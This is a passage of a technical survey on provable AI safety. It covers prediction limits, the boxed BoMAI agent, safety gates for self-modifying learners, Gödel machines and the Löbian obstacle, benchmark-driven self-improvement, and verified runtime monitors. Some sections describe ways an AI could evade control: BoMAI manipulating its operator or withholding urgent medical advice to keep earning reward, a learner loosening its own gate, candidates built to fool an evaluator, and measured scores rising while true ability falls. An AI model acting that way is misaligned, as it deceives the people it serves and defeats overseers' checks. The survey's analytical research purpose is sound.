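In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), Shane Legg asked whether a simple computable method could at least learn all simple sequences. He considered predictors that, for a given n, eventually predict every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate.

Such predictors exist for every n. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that write forever. The predictor has h built in. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have written k + 1 bits. It then predicts the next bit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Once k is large enough, only the programs that write forever can get that far, and the predictor makes no more errors. Since h has a value for every n, a correct predictor always exists, but no algorithm can compute h for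 every n.

Legg proved that a predictor of strength n must be at least about n bits long. Every predictor fails on some sequence whose program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor much shorter than n bits would fail on a sequence it was supposed to learn.

Legg used this to show that a formal system that proves only true statements can't prove that any predictor has strength n once n passes some threshold. Suppose a program searches the system's proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor has strength n. The program needs to contain only the system's rules and the number n, which takes about log n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a very short description of a predictor of strength n, which is impossible when n is large. For reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits. Very general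 predictors would then have to be developed mainly by experiment, and Legg extended this conclusion to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it high reward.

However, the theorem limits only what can be proved about a predictor's learning power. If a predictor is not wired to a safe's lock, it provably never opens the safe, whichever sequences it can learn. The theorem affects safety proofs only when the specification requires competence, as in "always gives good advice".

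The sequences that require these predictors are also of little practical interest. Legg describes a short predictor that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows the first one whose output matches those bits. It eventually predicts every sequence for which some program can compute the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large n, and 2ⁿ can be replaced with a much faster-growing function. A simple predictor can therefore provably learn any sequence a computer could feasibly generate, and a predictor that nobody can prove strong is better only on sequences that are practically impossible to compute.

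### Does a model of the world need Turing-completeness?

Some people who discuss AI safety online see a sharp divide at Turing-completeness. They argue that a learner is not general at all if its hypotheses come from a weaker language, and that this is why simple classifiers are harmless. One version of the argument is that physics is Turing-complete, since people can build computers, so a learner limited to weaker hypotheses couldn't model its surroundings.

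A LOOP program can simulate any Turing machine for any given number of steps. The sequence that shows what is on a computer's screen after each step is therefore primitive recursive, even if the computer runs forever. A learner whose hypotheses are all LOOP programs can model a world full of computers as events unfold. It may fail on a sequence that gives only the final results of extremely long computations, but a world that produces observations at a steady pace doesn't supply such sequences. Even defenders of the sharp divide accept that a total language with codata might be a good enough approximation. Hibbard (2008) likewise adapted a formal measure of intelligence from Turing machines to machines with finitely many states.

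The same argument shows that a weaker hypothesis class offers little protection. If LOOP programs can model computers, they may also model the people who use a learner's answers. One proposal in the online debate was a learner whose only output was a display of its internal state. Critics replied that such a system might model how its operators react to the display, and so affect the world through them. Removing unbounded loops from its hypotheses would not prevent this, because the operators' reactions take a limited time.

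Restricting the learner to total programs gives it Gold's guarantee of eventual success. But safety depends more on what the learner's outputs can affect and on the criterion it uses to select them.

### BoMAI: a sealed room and a memory penalty

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a design with a safety theorem and an extremely broad hypothesis class. Its hypotheses cover every world that a Turing machine with a supply of random bits could simulate. BoMAI addresses the danger that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner might get the most reward by taking control of the reward's source and of anyone who could interfere.

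BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room and communicates by text with a human operator, who enters a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. It acts only to maximise the reward for the current episode. Anything it could cause outside the room would happen after the door opened, too late to increase that reward.

In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, most often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from this. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor takes over less and less often, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true behaviour. The opposite-bit argument implies that no computer could run a learner that meets this standard in every computable world. BoMAI is therefore an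 ideal, like Solomonoff's predictor, and Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable".

The sealed room isn't enough to make BoMAI safe, because BoMAI acts on a model of the world that it has learned. Consider two models that have both fitted every observation so far:

- The reward is the number that the operator types.
- The reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer.

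These models give the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the cell. But if BoMAI used the memory-cell model, it might persuade the operator to start something outside that would later change the cell. Ordinary experience would never provide evidence against the memory-cell model, so Cohen and colleagues reduce its weight from the start.

BoMAI gives less initial weight to models that need more memory during an episode. While a model is computing an episode's observations and rewards, it can use only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ. Between episodes, its memory is unlimited. The model's initial weight includes the factor βˡ (β to the power of ℓ), where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1/1,000, a model that needs ten more cells than another has a factor 10³⁰ times smaller. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can wait until the episode ends to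 compute outside events. The memory-cell model has to compute the outside consequences of BoMAI's actions before it can produce the reward, which should take more memory.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside effects of the current episode's actions. Their main assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model. Under this assumption, they prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. The model BoMAI uses eventually becomes accurate, and with a small enough β it probably needs no more memory than the true one, so by the assumption it is benign.

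The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), looks for evidence for the assumption in a public ranking of learning programs. For each of ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or walking on two legs, it takes the smallest network that scored above the median. The widest layer had 8 to 24 units for the tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for the two tasks with 24 variables. This evidence is weak because programmers often choose a network's size for convenience. It also compares different tasks, whereas the assumption concerns a room alone and the same room with its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues present the evidence as preliminary.

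### Why the guarantee comes late

The theorem does not specify when BoMAI becomes unambitious. Until enough evidence has accumulated, BoMAI may use an inaccurate model in which power over the outside world increases reward. The delay could be very long, because BoMAI follows the single most probable model. For such learners, Legg and colleagues' general bound on errors grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true model's initial weight, while the bound for weighted voting grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. A severe memory penalty makes eventual safety more certain, but it also lowers the true model's weight and so may delay that safety.

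Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

In a discussion of an earlier version, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano criticised the reliance on limits. Whenever BoMAI acts on a model that predicts the results wrongly, the model loses weight. Christiano argued that BoMAI could therefore act on a mistaken incentive only finitely many times, even without special treatment of memory. A guarantee about the limit is easier to obtain than it sounds, because it doesn't cover what might go irreversibly wrong in the meantime. Cohen replied that the design was meant to make dangerous models unlikely in advance, so that BoMAI wouldn't have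 to learn by trying dangerous plans.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected to Cohen's description of BoMAI as benign. If BoMAI could manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward, it would. In Dai's example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment. BoMAI would say no even if they do, because the operator would otherwise leave the room and end the episode. Cohen changed "benign" to "unambitious" in the title to match what the theorem showed.

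BoMAI still counts against Reading 3, at least as a claim about what mathematics allows. If the assumptions hold, a learner that considers every computable world has a proved safety property, and the proof doesn't require predicting what the learner will write on the screen. However, this proof is weaker than the one for the universal program with the cut wire, which holds from the first step. The operator eventually leaves the room and can carry out BoMAI's suggestions, so the proof depends on what BoMAI has learned, and only the limit theorem covers that.

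### How many examples are enough

A guarantee about the limit is of little use to someone who has trained a spam filter on 10,000 messages and wants to know how well it will work on new ones. Learning theory has a stricter standard, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It requires that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to come close to the best hypothesis in the class, whatever their source.

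A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is at least k" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single point yes or no, depending on k, but no such rule labels the smaller of two points yes and the larger no. The 1,024 hypotheses from earlier have a VC dimension of at most 10, because 11 points have 2,048 possible labellings.

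In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study learners that change their own hypothesis class. They combine every hypothesis such a learner could reach into one class. PAC learnability survives self-modification exactly when this combined class has a finite VC dimension. It isn't enough for each separate class to have a finite VC dimension, as their polynomial example shows.

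The learner in this example labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, so its sign can change only once. It can label any two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so the class has a VC dimension of d + 1.

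Suppose the learner raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score on its data. With 20 different points, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels perfectly, even if they come from coin tosses, so a perfect score would be no help in predicting the next point. The class of polynomials up to any given degree has a finite VC dimension, but without a cap on the degree the combined class has an infinite one, and no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee accurate predictions.

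Whether a class can be learned from a number of examples fixed in advance therefore depends on its VC dimension, not on whether its language is Turing-complete. The sign of a polynomial is easy to compute, but the class of polynomials of all degrees has infinite VC dimension and can't be learned this way. A set of 1,024 total programs can be, even if the programs are written in a Turing-complete language. A class with infinite VC dimension may still be learnable in Gold's sense, which doesn't require fixing the number of examples in advance.

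A low VC dimension isn't enough if the learner has too little memory. Wang and colleagues consider the rule "yes if x is at least k" for every whole number k. This class of rules has VC dimension 1, but a learner with a fixed number of memory states can't distinguish all the possible values of k, however many examples it gets.

### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that applies two tests before each change a learner makes to itself. The capacity test requires the new hypothesis class to lie within a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number of training examples, m. The validation test requires the error rate on examples the learner didn't train on to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for inaccuracy in the measurement and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting.

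For example, let ε be 2 percentage points and τ be 1 point, so that the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. If it falls from 20 to 15 percent, the true error was at least 18 percent before and is at most 17 percent now. If the true error starts at 20 percent, at most 20 changes can pass, because each one lowers it by at least one point and it cannot fall below zero. The error plays the same role as the termination measure in the division program.

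The value of ε must hold for every hypothesis in the family at once, which is possible because the cap limits the family's VC dimension. The guarantee then holds with high probability, even if the learner uses the same validation examples for every change. But someone must choose the family and the thresholds before looking at those examples. The examples must also be drawn independently from one unchanging source, which is often untrue for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

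The cap is stricter than many learners need in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do well on new data even when worst-case bounds predict otherwise. They defend the cap as a condition for a guarantee, because a learner that keeps enlarging its own class could move outside the circumstances in which such networks do well.

The Two-Gate rule guarantees generalisation, meaning that improvements carry over to new examples from the same source, but it doesn't guarantee that the program is harmless. A program that predicts which pensioners will fall for a scam can pass both tests by becoming more accurate.

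If the learner can change the gate, and a looser cap would improve its score, it may also remove the restriction that the guarantee depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the gate stay fixed, be enforced by something outside the learner, or change only in ways that preserve the cap. They don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gate itself.

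## Systems that rewrite themselves

The Two-Gate rule works only if the learner can't change the gate. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite all of its own software, including the part that decides which rewrites to accept, but only after it proves that the rewrite is worthwhile.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it can't insert an invalid step. It looks for a proof that switching immediately to some new program would yield higher expected utility than keeping the current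 software. Once it finds one, the machine makes the switch.

If the machine keeps its current software, it can continue searching for a better rewrite. Suppose it finds a rewrite that would make it 10 percent faster, but it would probably find a much better one soon if it kept looking. If the first change would spoil that chance, keeping the current software has higher utility, and the machine can't prove from true axioms that it should switch. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

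This gate is sound if the axioms are true, but it guarantees only higher utility, so safety would need a separate specification. If the utility function counts only reward, and harming someone would provably bring more reward, the machine will accept a rewrite that causes that harm.

Requiring a proof also means that a Gödel machine can miss real improvements. Even with unlimited resources, it "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". Schmidhuber doesn't consider this a problem since, in his view, people can't do much without a proof either. But people often adopt a change because it did well in tests, whereas a Gödel machine can use test results only if its axioms let it derive something from them.

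*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. Let a program score 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Replacing p with q is an improvement if p scores 0 and q scores 1. An algorithm can list every replacement the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to this list would give a complete list of improvements, and therefore a list of all the programs that score 0. But some programs score 0 because they run forever, and no algorithm can list all the programs that score 0.

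### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises if the new version of a machine also makes its decisions by proof. Suppose an agent acts only if a formal system T proves the action safe, and it has to decide whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs the general principle that whatever T proves safe is safe.

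T can't prove this principle about itself, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. In the version given by *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a sufficiently strong system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The system can therefore prove that implication only for statements it can also prove.

The program q from the first section, which opens the safe if it finds a proof in T that q is safe, shows why. Suppose T could prove that if T proves q safe, then q is safe. T could then prove each of the following:

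1. If T proves q safe, q will find the proof and open the safe.
2. If T proves q safe, q is safe and will not open it.
3. T therefore doesn't prove q safe, so the search finds nothing and the safe stays closed.

The last line amounts to a proof in T that q is safe. q would then find this proof and open the safe, so T would have proved something false. If T proves only truths, it can't prove the general principle, and the agent can't approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. *Tiling agents* describes the aim as an agent that tiles, meaning it creates similar or better versions of itself, which then do the same.

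The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system that T can prove sound. But that successor could approve only an agent with a still weaker system, so reasoning ability would decline with each generation. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The same paper offers a third solution, which adds a separate concept of what an agent may assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic of knowledge and belief instead, after showing that several standard versions become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves. Demski's *Understanding Trust* looks for similar results about agents that maximise expected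 utility.

How much the obstacle matters depends on who has to trust the logic. People who use a proof checker accept its logic, T, without requiring the checker to prove T sound. A designer can add a checker that the system cannot modify and that accepts a rewrite only if it comes with a proof in T that the new program meets the specification. If T proves only true statements, every accepted program meets the specification, and no version of the system has to prove anything about T.

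The drawback is that the system can't improve the gate or its logic. The gate also can't accept a successor whose safety depends entirely on its own proofs being right. The safety proof has to rest on something simpler, such as the successor having no instruction that reaches the safe.

### Tests instead of proofs

A Gödel machine must prove that a change to its own code is useful before making it. Such proofs are especially hard to find for AI systems. For example, an extra testing tool might help one AI programming agent and hinder another, depending on how its language model was trained. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a benchmark of programming tasks.

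The system starts with one agent, a language model with fixed parameters and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own Python code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because its descendants may do better. The best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, which uses tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

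Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that solve more programming tasks are also better at modifying themselves. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to measure this ability to self-modify more directly. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the combined productivity of an agent and its descendants (a clade).

The agents write Python, which is Turing-complete, so in principle they could turn themselves into any program. Zhang and colleagues kept them in an isolated sandbox with human oversight. The agents can't change the archive or the rule that selects from it.

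Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change is beneficial without restrictive assumptions. This is plausible, because a change's usefulness depends on how a particular language model responds to a particular tool. But a safety property can be much easier to prove. For example, if the sandbox has no network connection, the agents can't send data over the network, however they rewrite themselves.

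### Gumbau Mezquita's dichotomy

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe while it continues to change what it computes. In this framework, self-modification is a transition operator Φ, a computable function that takes the number of any program and always returns the number of that program's next version. Applying Φ repeatedly produces an endless sequence of versions.

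Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 7 concerns a safety property P of the function a program computes, and it has three conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, their next versions also compute the same function.
- A program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Under the theorem's conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether one modification leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem directly. The first condition makes keeping the same status a semantic property. The second gives a function that has this property because it is unsafe before and after the modification, and the third gives one that lacks it. The property is therefore non-trivial, and so undecidable.

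From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if the current one is known to be. Certification of lasting safety is "available only if the trace is eventually static". The trace is the sequence of versions, and it is static once they all compute the same function, even if their code still changes. Gumbau Mezquita equates such systems with narrow AI and infers that nobody can permanently certify a general AI as safe.

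### A system that never stops changing

A small example meets all the conditions of Theorem 7 but contradicts this conclusion. In this example, a program is safe if it returns a whole number from 0 to 100 on every input, and the function g that it computes is treated as the sequence g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on. If g(0) is 0, the operator turns g into the function that is undefined everywhere. Otherwise it repeats the first term, giving g(0), g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on.

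This operator is easy to write as a program transformation. The new version first runs the old program on 0. If the answer is 0, the new version loops forever. Otherwise it returns that answer on input 0, and on any larger input n it returns the old program's answer for n − 1.

The first condition holds because the new function depends only on the old one. A program that never returns is unsafe, and its next version never returns either, because it waits forever for the old program's answer on 0. The program that always returns 0 is safe, but its next version is undefined everywhere. Theorem 7 therefore applies, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether a modification preserves its status as safe or unsafe.

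Now start with a program that computes the sequence 1, 2, 1, 1 and so on:

```
start:              1, 2, 1, 1, 1, ...
after one change:   1, 1, 2, 1, 1, ...
after two changes:  1, 1, 1, 2, 1, ...
```

The 2 moves one place to the right each time, so no two versions compute the same function and the system never becomes static. The invariant is that the program returns a number from 0 to 100 on every input and that its first value isn't 0. The first version satisfies this. If one version satisfies it, so does the next, because the operator shifts the sequence without changing the first value or adding new numbers. By induction, the invariant holds for all of the infinitely many versions, so the system is always safe.

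The example also contradicts the claim about the next step. A program known to be safe is certain to halt, so one can run it on 0. If it returns 0, the next version will be unsafe. Otherwise, every later version will be safe. The problem is undecidable for arbitrary programs only because one doesn't know whether they are safe, or even whether they halt on 0.

Gumbau Mezquita's own example of an operator that meets the conditions has the same problem. In that example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the operator makes a program undefined everywhere except at 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so the answer for a program known to be safe is always no. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from Theorem 7.

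The argument for the dichotomy uses no facts about intelligence or learning and is supposed to hold for every operator that meets the conditions, so it should cover a system that shifts a sequence, even if one could object that shifting isn't self-improvement and that such a system isn't general. Like Rice's theorem, Theorem 7 establishes Reading 1, here for a property of modifications. A designer who chooses both the starting program and the operator can still find an invariant.

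### Supervisors and finite tests

Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI supervise the first. On this view, a supervisor that can assess everything a general AI might do must itself be a general AI, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor that checks proofs can be less capable than the system it supervises, as in proof-carrying code, and it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

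Another of the paper's theorems is more relevant to systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine. It applies to any check, such as a benchmark, that approves a program solely because it behaves correctly on a finite set of inputs. For every such check, there is a sequence of versions that all pass but are all unsafe, because each behaves correctly on the tested inputs and wrongly on others. The theorem doesn't apply to a proof checker, which reads the program's code and can verify an argument that covers every input.

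The paper also rightly points out that checking a new version takes time, and a system that switches to that version before the check is finished runs without a certificate in the meantime. To avoid this, the system can keep running the old version, or stop, until the result is known.

### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser and colleagues study gates for improvement. As before, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current program p halts and outputs 0, so it scores 0. The gate must always halt, and it should accept a candidate exactly when the candidate scores higher than p.

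The construction behind Reading 4 shows that no such gate exists. The candidate runs the gate on itself and outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects, so it is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they think it isolates a real problem, because an AI that can predict its evaluator can produce changes that the evaluator accepts but that are no better.

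Finding one improvement looks easier than judging every proposal, so Moser and colleagues consider a searcher that receives the code of the program generating the proposals. The searcher must return an improvement if the program proposes one, and report failure otherwise.

This is impossible too. Let the first proposal be a program that runs the searcher on this list and outputs 0 if the searcher chooses the first proposal, and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of p. If the searcher chooses the first proposal, that proposal scores 0 and isn't an improvement. If it doesn't, the first proposal is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has missed it.

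Randomness doesn't help a gate. If a gate always halts and errs with probability at most one third, a deterministic program can simulate every sequence of coin flips and return the majority answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorems rule out. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but it still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that asks a human, since a human isn't an algorithm in the required sense.

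Limiting computation restores the guarantees in a weaker form. Suppose the gate counts a program as successful only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and examines a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit. The gate can then run everything and select an improvement if there is one. The self-referential candidate is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

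### Measured and true scores

The limited gate's guarantee applies only to the score it measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls.

For example, a program might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit. Its true score is 10, and its measured score is 0. The first update makes one task fast and breaks another, so the measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. Each later update does the same. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. The gate approved every update, even though together they removed half of the program's abilities.

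No program in this series refers to itself or is designed to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. A gate requiring proof that the new version still solves every task the old one did would have rejected the first update. The example means that the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark score could rise while its performance falls on anything the benchmark doesn't measure.

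### Learned filters

In practice, many gates are classifiers, which learn from examples to tell safe changes from unsafe ones. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that such gates can't support endless safe self-improvement, for statistical reasons unrelated to undecidability.

A classifier sees certain features of a proposed change. Suppose that no combination of features is more than ten times as common among safe changes as among unsafe ones. A filter that lets through one in a million unsafe changes then accepts at most ten in a million safe ones. Scrivens's more general bound is

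true acceptance rate ≤ C × (false acceptance rate)^β,

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how much the safe and unsafe changes overlap.

An endlessly improving system should accept infinitely many good changes but only a finite expected number of bad ones. The filter could limit the bad changes by reducing its false acceptance rate to 1/n² at the n-th step. If β is 2/3, its true acceptance rate is then at most C/n^(4/3). These rates also have a finite sum, so the expected number of good changes it accepts is finite too.

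The argument works whenever the false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p > 1. Scrivens notes that it fails for some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n). Under those schedules, the best classifier might satisfy both requirements. A second theorem covers every schedule over a limited number of steps.

In the main example for this theorem, the system proposes a million changes, and the filter's false acceptance rates may add up to at most 1. The best strategy is to allow a rate of one in a million for each change. Scrivens assumes that the filter's evidence for safety follows a bell curve for both safe and unsafe changes, with the average for safe changes one standard deviation higher. To exclude all but one in a million unsafe changes, the filter must set its threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above their average. This is about 3.75 standard deviations above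 the average for safe changes, and about 87 in a million safe changes exceed it. The filter therefore accepts at most about 87 safe changes, compared with about 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half of all proposals and never accepts an unsafe one.

### Safe neighbourhoods

The verifier in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) starts with parameters already shown to be safe and accepts new ones that are close enough to them. Scrivens tested it on a simulated robot whose controller has 240 parameters. On 100 fixed routes, the robot never came closer than 0.326 to an obstacle. Scrivens estimated that changing the parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most 44.57 × d. A change smaller than 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073, therefore can't cause a collision on these routes, but the guarantee doesn't extend to others.

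The comparison of 87 with 500,000 is misleading, because the verifier accepts half of all proposals only if they are very small. For this robot, the random change to each parameter must typically be about 0.00033. Scrivens tested the classifiers on changes about 30 times as large. The verifier would accept fewer than one in a million changes of that size, so it would probably accept none in a million steps. The classifiers would hardly do better, since safe and unsafe changes in three other simulated robots were separated by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Scrivens's formula allows fewer than two accepted improvements at that separation.

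The system can move further by running a full safety check on new parameters and drawing a new safe neighbourhood around them. Scrivens did this repeatedly with a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. The verifier accepted no unsafe changes in four of five runs, but accepted six in the fifth. The method depends on a correct limit on how much behaviour can change, and this test used an estimate.

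Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and allowed 147,456 of them to change. A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the original value. All 50 changes tested inside the neighbourhood met this condition, and the verifier accepted about 35 percent of proposals.

This is weak evidence for a guarantee. Scrivens estimated the limit on behavioural change from 100 random probes and multiplied it by five as a precaution, but did not prove that the limit holds. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of several percent. Of 100 changes outside the neighbourhood, 92 were also safe, so most changes were harmless whether or not the verifier would have accepted them. A model that predicts text well can still give dangerous advice.

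In experiments on a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the results depended heavily on the definition of safety. Scrivens accepted 79 percent of 200 training steps without a full check, and a test with ten prompts found no violations. In a second run, with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full checks failed, and the final model also failed.

### What the classifiers can see

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification instead of classification. But the verifier is also a rule that accepts some parameters and rejects others, so one may wonder why the bound doesn't apply to it.

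Scrivens's bound depends on the assumption that any set of feature values that sometimes occurs with safe changes also sometimes occurs with unsafe ones, so there is no region in which a classifier can accept changes without risk. This assumption is reasonable if the classifier is given only a rough summary of each change. But if it is given all the parameters, the verifier's safe neighbourhood is such a region, because it contains only safe changes. The assumption is then false, and the bound doesn't hold.

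Scrivens defends the assumption by saying that if the two kinds of change were perfectly separable, nobody would need a gate. But there are intermediate cases, in which some changes are recognisably safe and others are ambiguous. Some classifiers in the experiments had access to all 240 parameters of the first robot's controller and still accepted unsafe changes. The theorem doesn't explain these errors, which occurred because the classifiers had learned from a limited number of examples. A classifier that learned to accept only changes within the safe neighbourhood would never accept an unsafe one, though somebody would still have to prove that the neighbourhood is safe.

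## An unrestricted learner behind a verified monitor

Scrivens's verifier judges each change to a controller's parameters before the controller uses them. A monitor acts later, checking each action of the running system and blocking or replacing those that break the specification. The learning part can change in any way, because the proof covers only the monitor and the route from the learner to the outside world.

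### A universal program that never prints a 7

For example, a universal program could write its output in the digits 0 to 9, with every digit passing through a filter that deletes each 7 and prints the rest. Only the filter has access to the printer.

As with the cut wire, the proof of safety doesn't depend on the program inside. The system never prints a 7, because the filter's one printing instruction runs only after the digit passes a test that it isn't 7.

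With the filter, the system can still compute everything computable, though it may have to write some answers in a different notation. For example, a user who needs an answer containing a 7 can have the program write it in binary, because the filter lets every 0 and 1 through.

The change of notation also limits how useful the guarantee is. In binary, 7 is 111, so a reader who knows the code receives the number anyway. The filter helps when the symbol itself does the damage, for example by opening a safe, but not when the damage comes from what a reader learns. A disguised request can get past Melo and colleagues' judge for the same reason.

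### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program takes and can stop the program before the next one. Such a monitor has no information about the program's future, or about what the program would have done with other inputs. A rule must therefore meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
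- Once the beginning of a run breaks the rule, no continuation can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps.

Rules of this kind are safety properties in the technical sense. They forbid some event, and any violation happens at a definite moment. Examples are "never open the safe" and Schneider's rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. For Schneider's rule, the monitor only has to store whether the program has read a file.

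"Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property. However long a request has waited, the answer could still come, so there is never a moment when the monitor should step in. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing, and stopping the seller doesn't help the customer. Rules against leaking secrets fail the first condition, because they compare what a program reports for different secrets.

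A monitor can't enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

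Monitors that can also delay and insert actions are somewhat more powerful. Such a monitor could hold the customer's payment until the seller has delivered, so that no payment goes through without a delivery, but it couldn't make the seller deliver.

Schneider adds two practical requirements. The program must be unable to alter the monitor, which an isolation proof like seL4's can help guarantee. The monitor must also cover every route to the forbidden action. A ban on sending messages fails if the program can send them in a way the designers overlooked.

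### A learned driver and a verified brake

A monitor can halt a program at once, but a car needs time to stop, so the monitor has to act well before a collision and keep the car in states from which it can still stop. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains the method for a train, and the method works the same way for a car approaching a stationary obstacle.

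Let d be the distance to the obstacle in metres, v the speed, and b the deceleration under full braking. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with b = 8, that is 400/16, or 25 metres.

Every half-second, a learned driver proposes an acceleration a. The monitor adds the distance the car would cover in that half-second to the distance it would then need to stop, and permits the proposal only if the total is at most d:

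v/2 + a/8 + (v + a/2)²/(2b) ≤ d

If the total is larger, the monitor applies the brakes fully for that half-second. (If the car would come to rest within the half-second, the monitor compares d with the distance to that point instead.)

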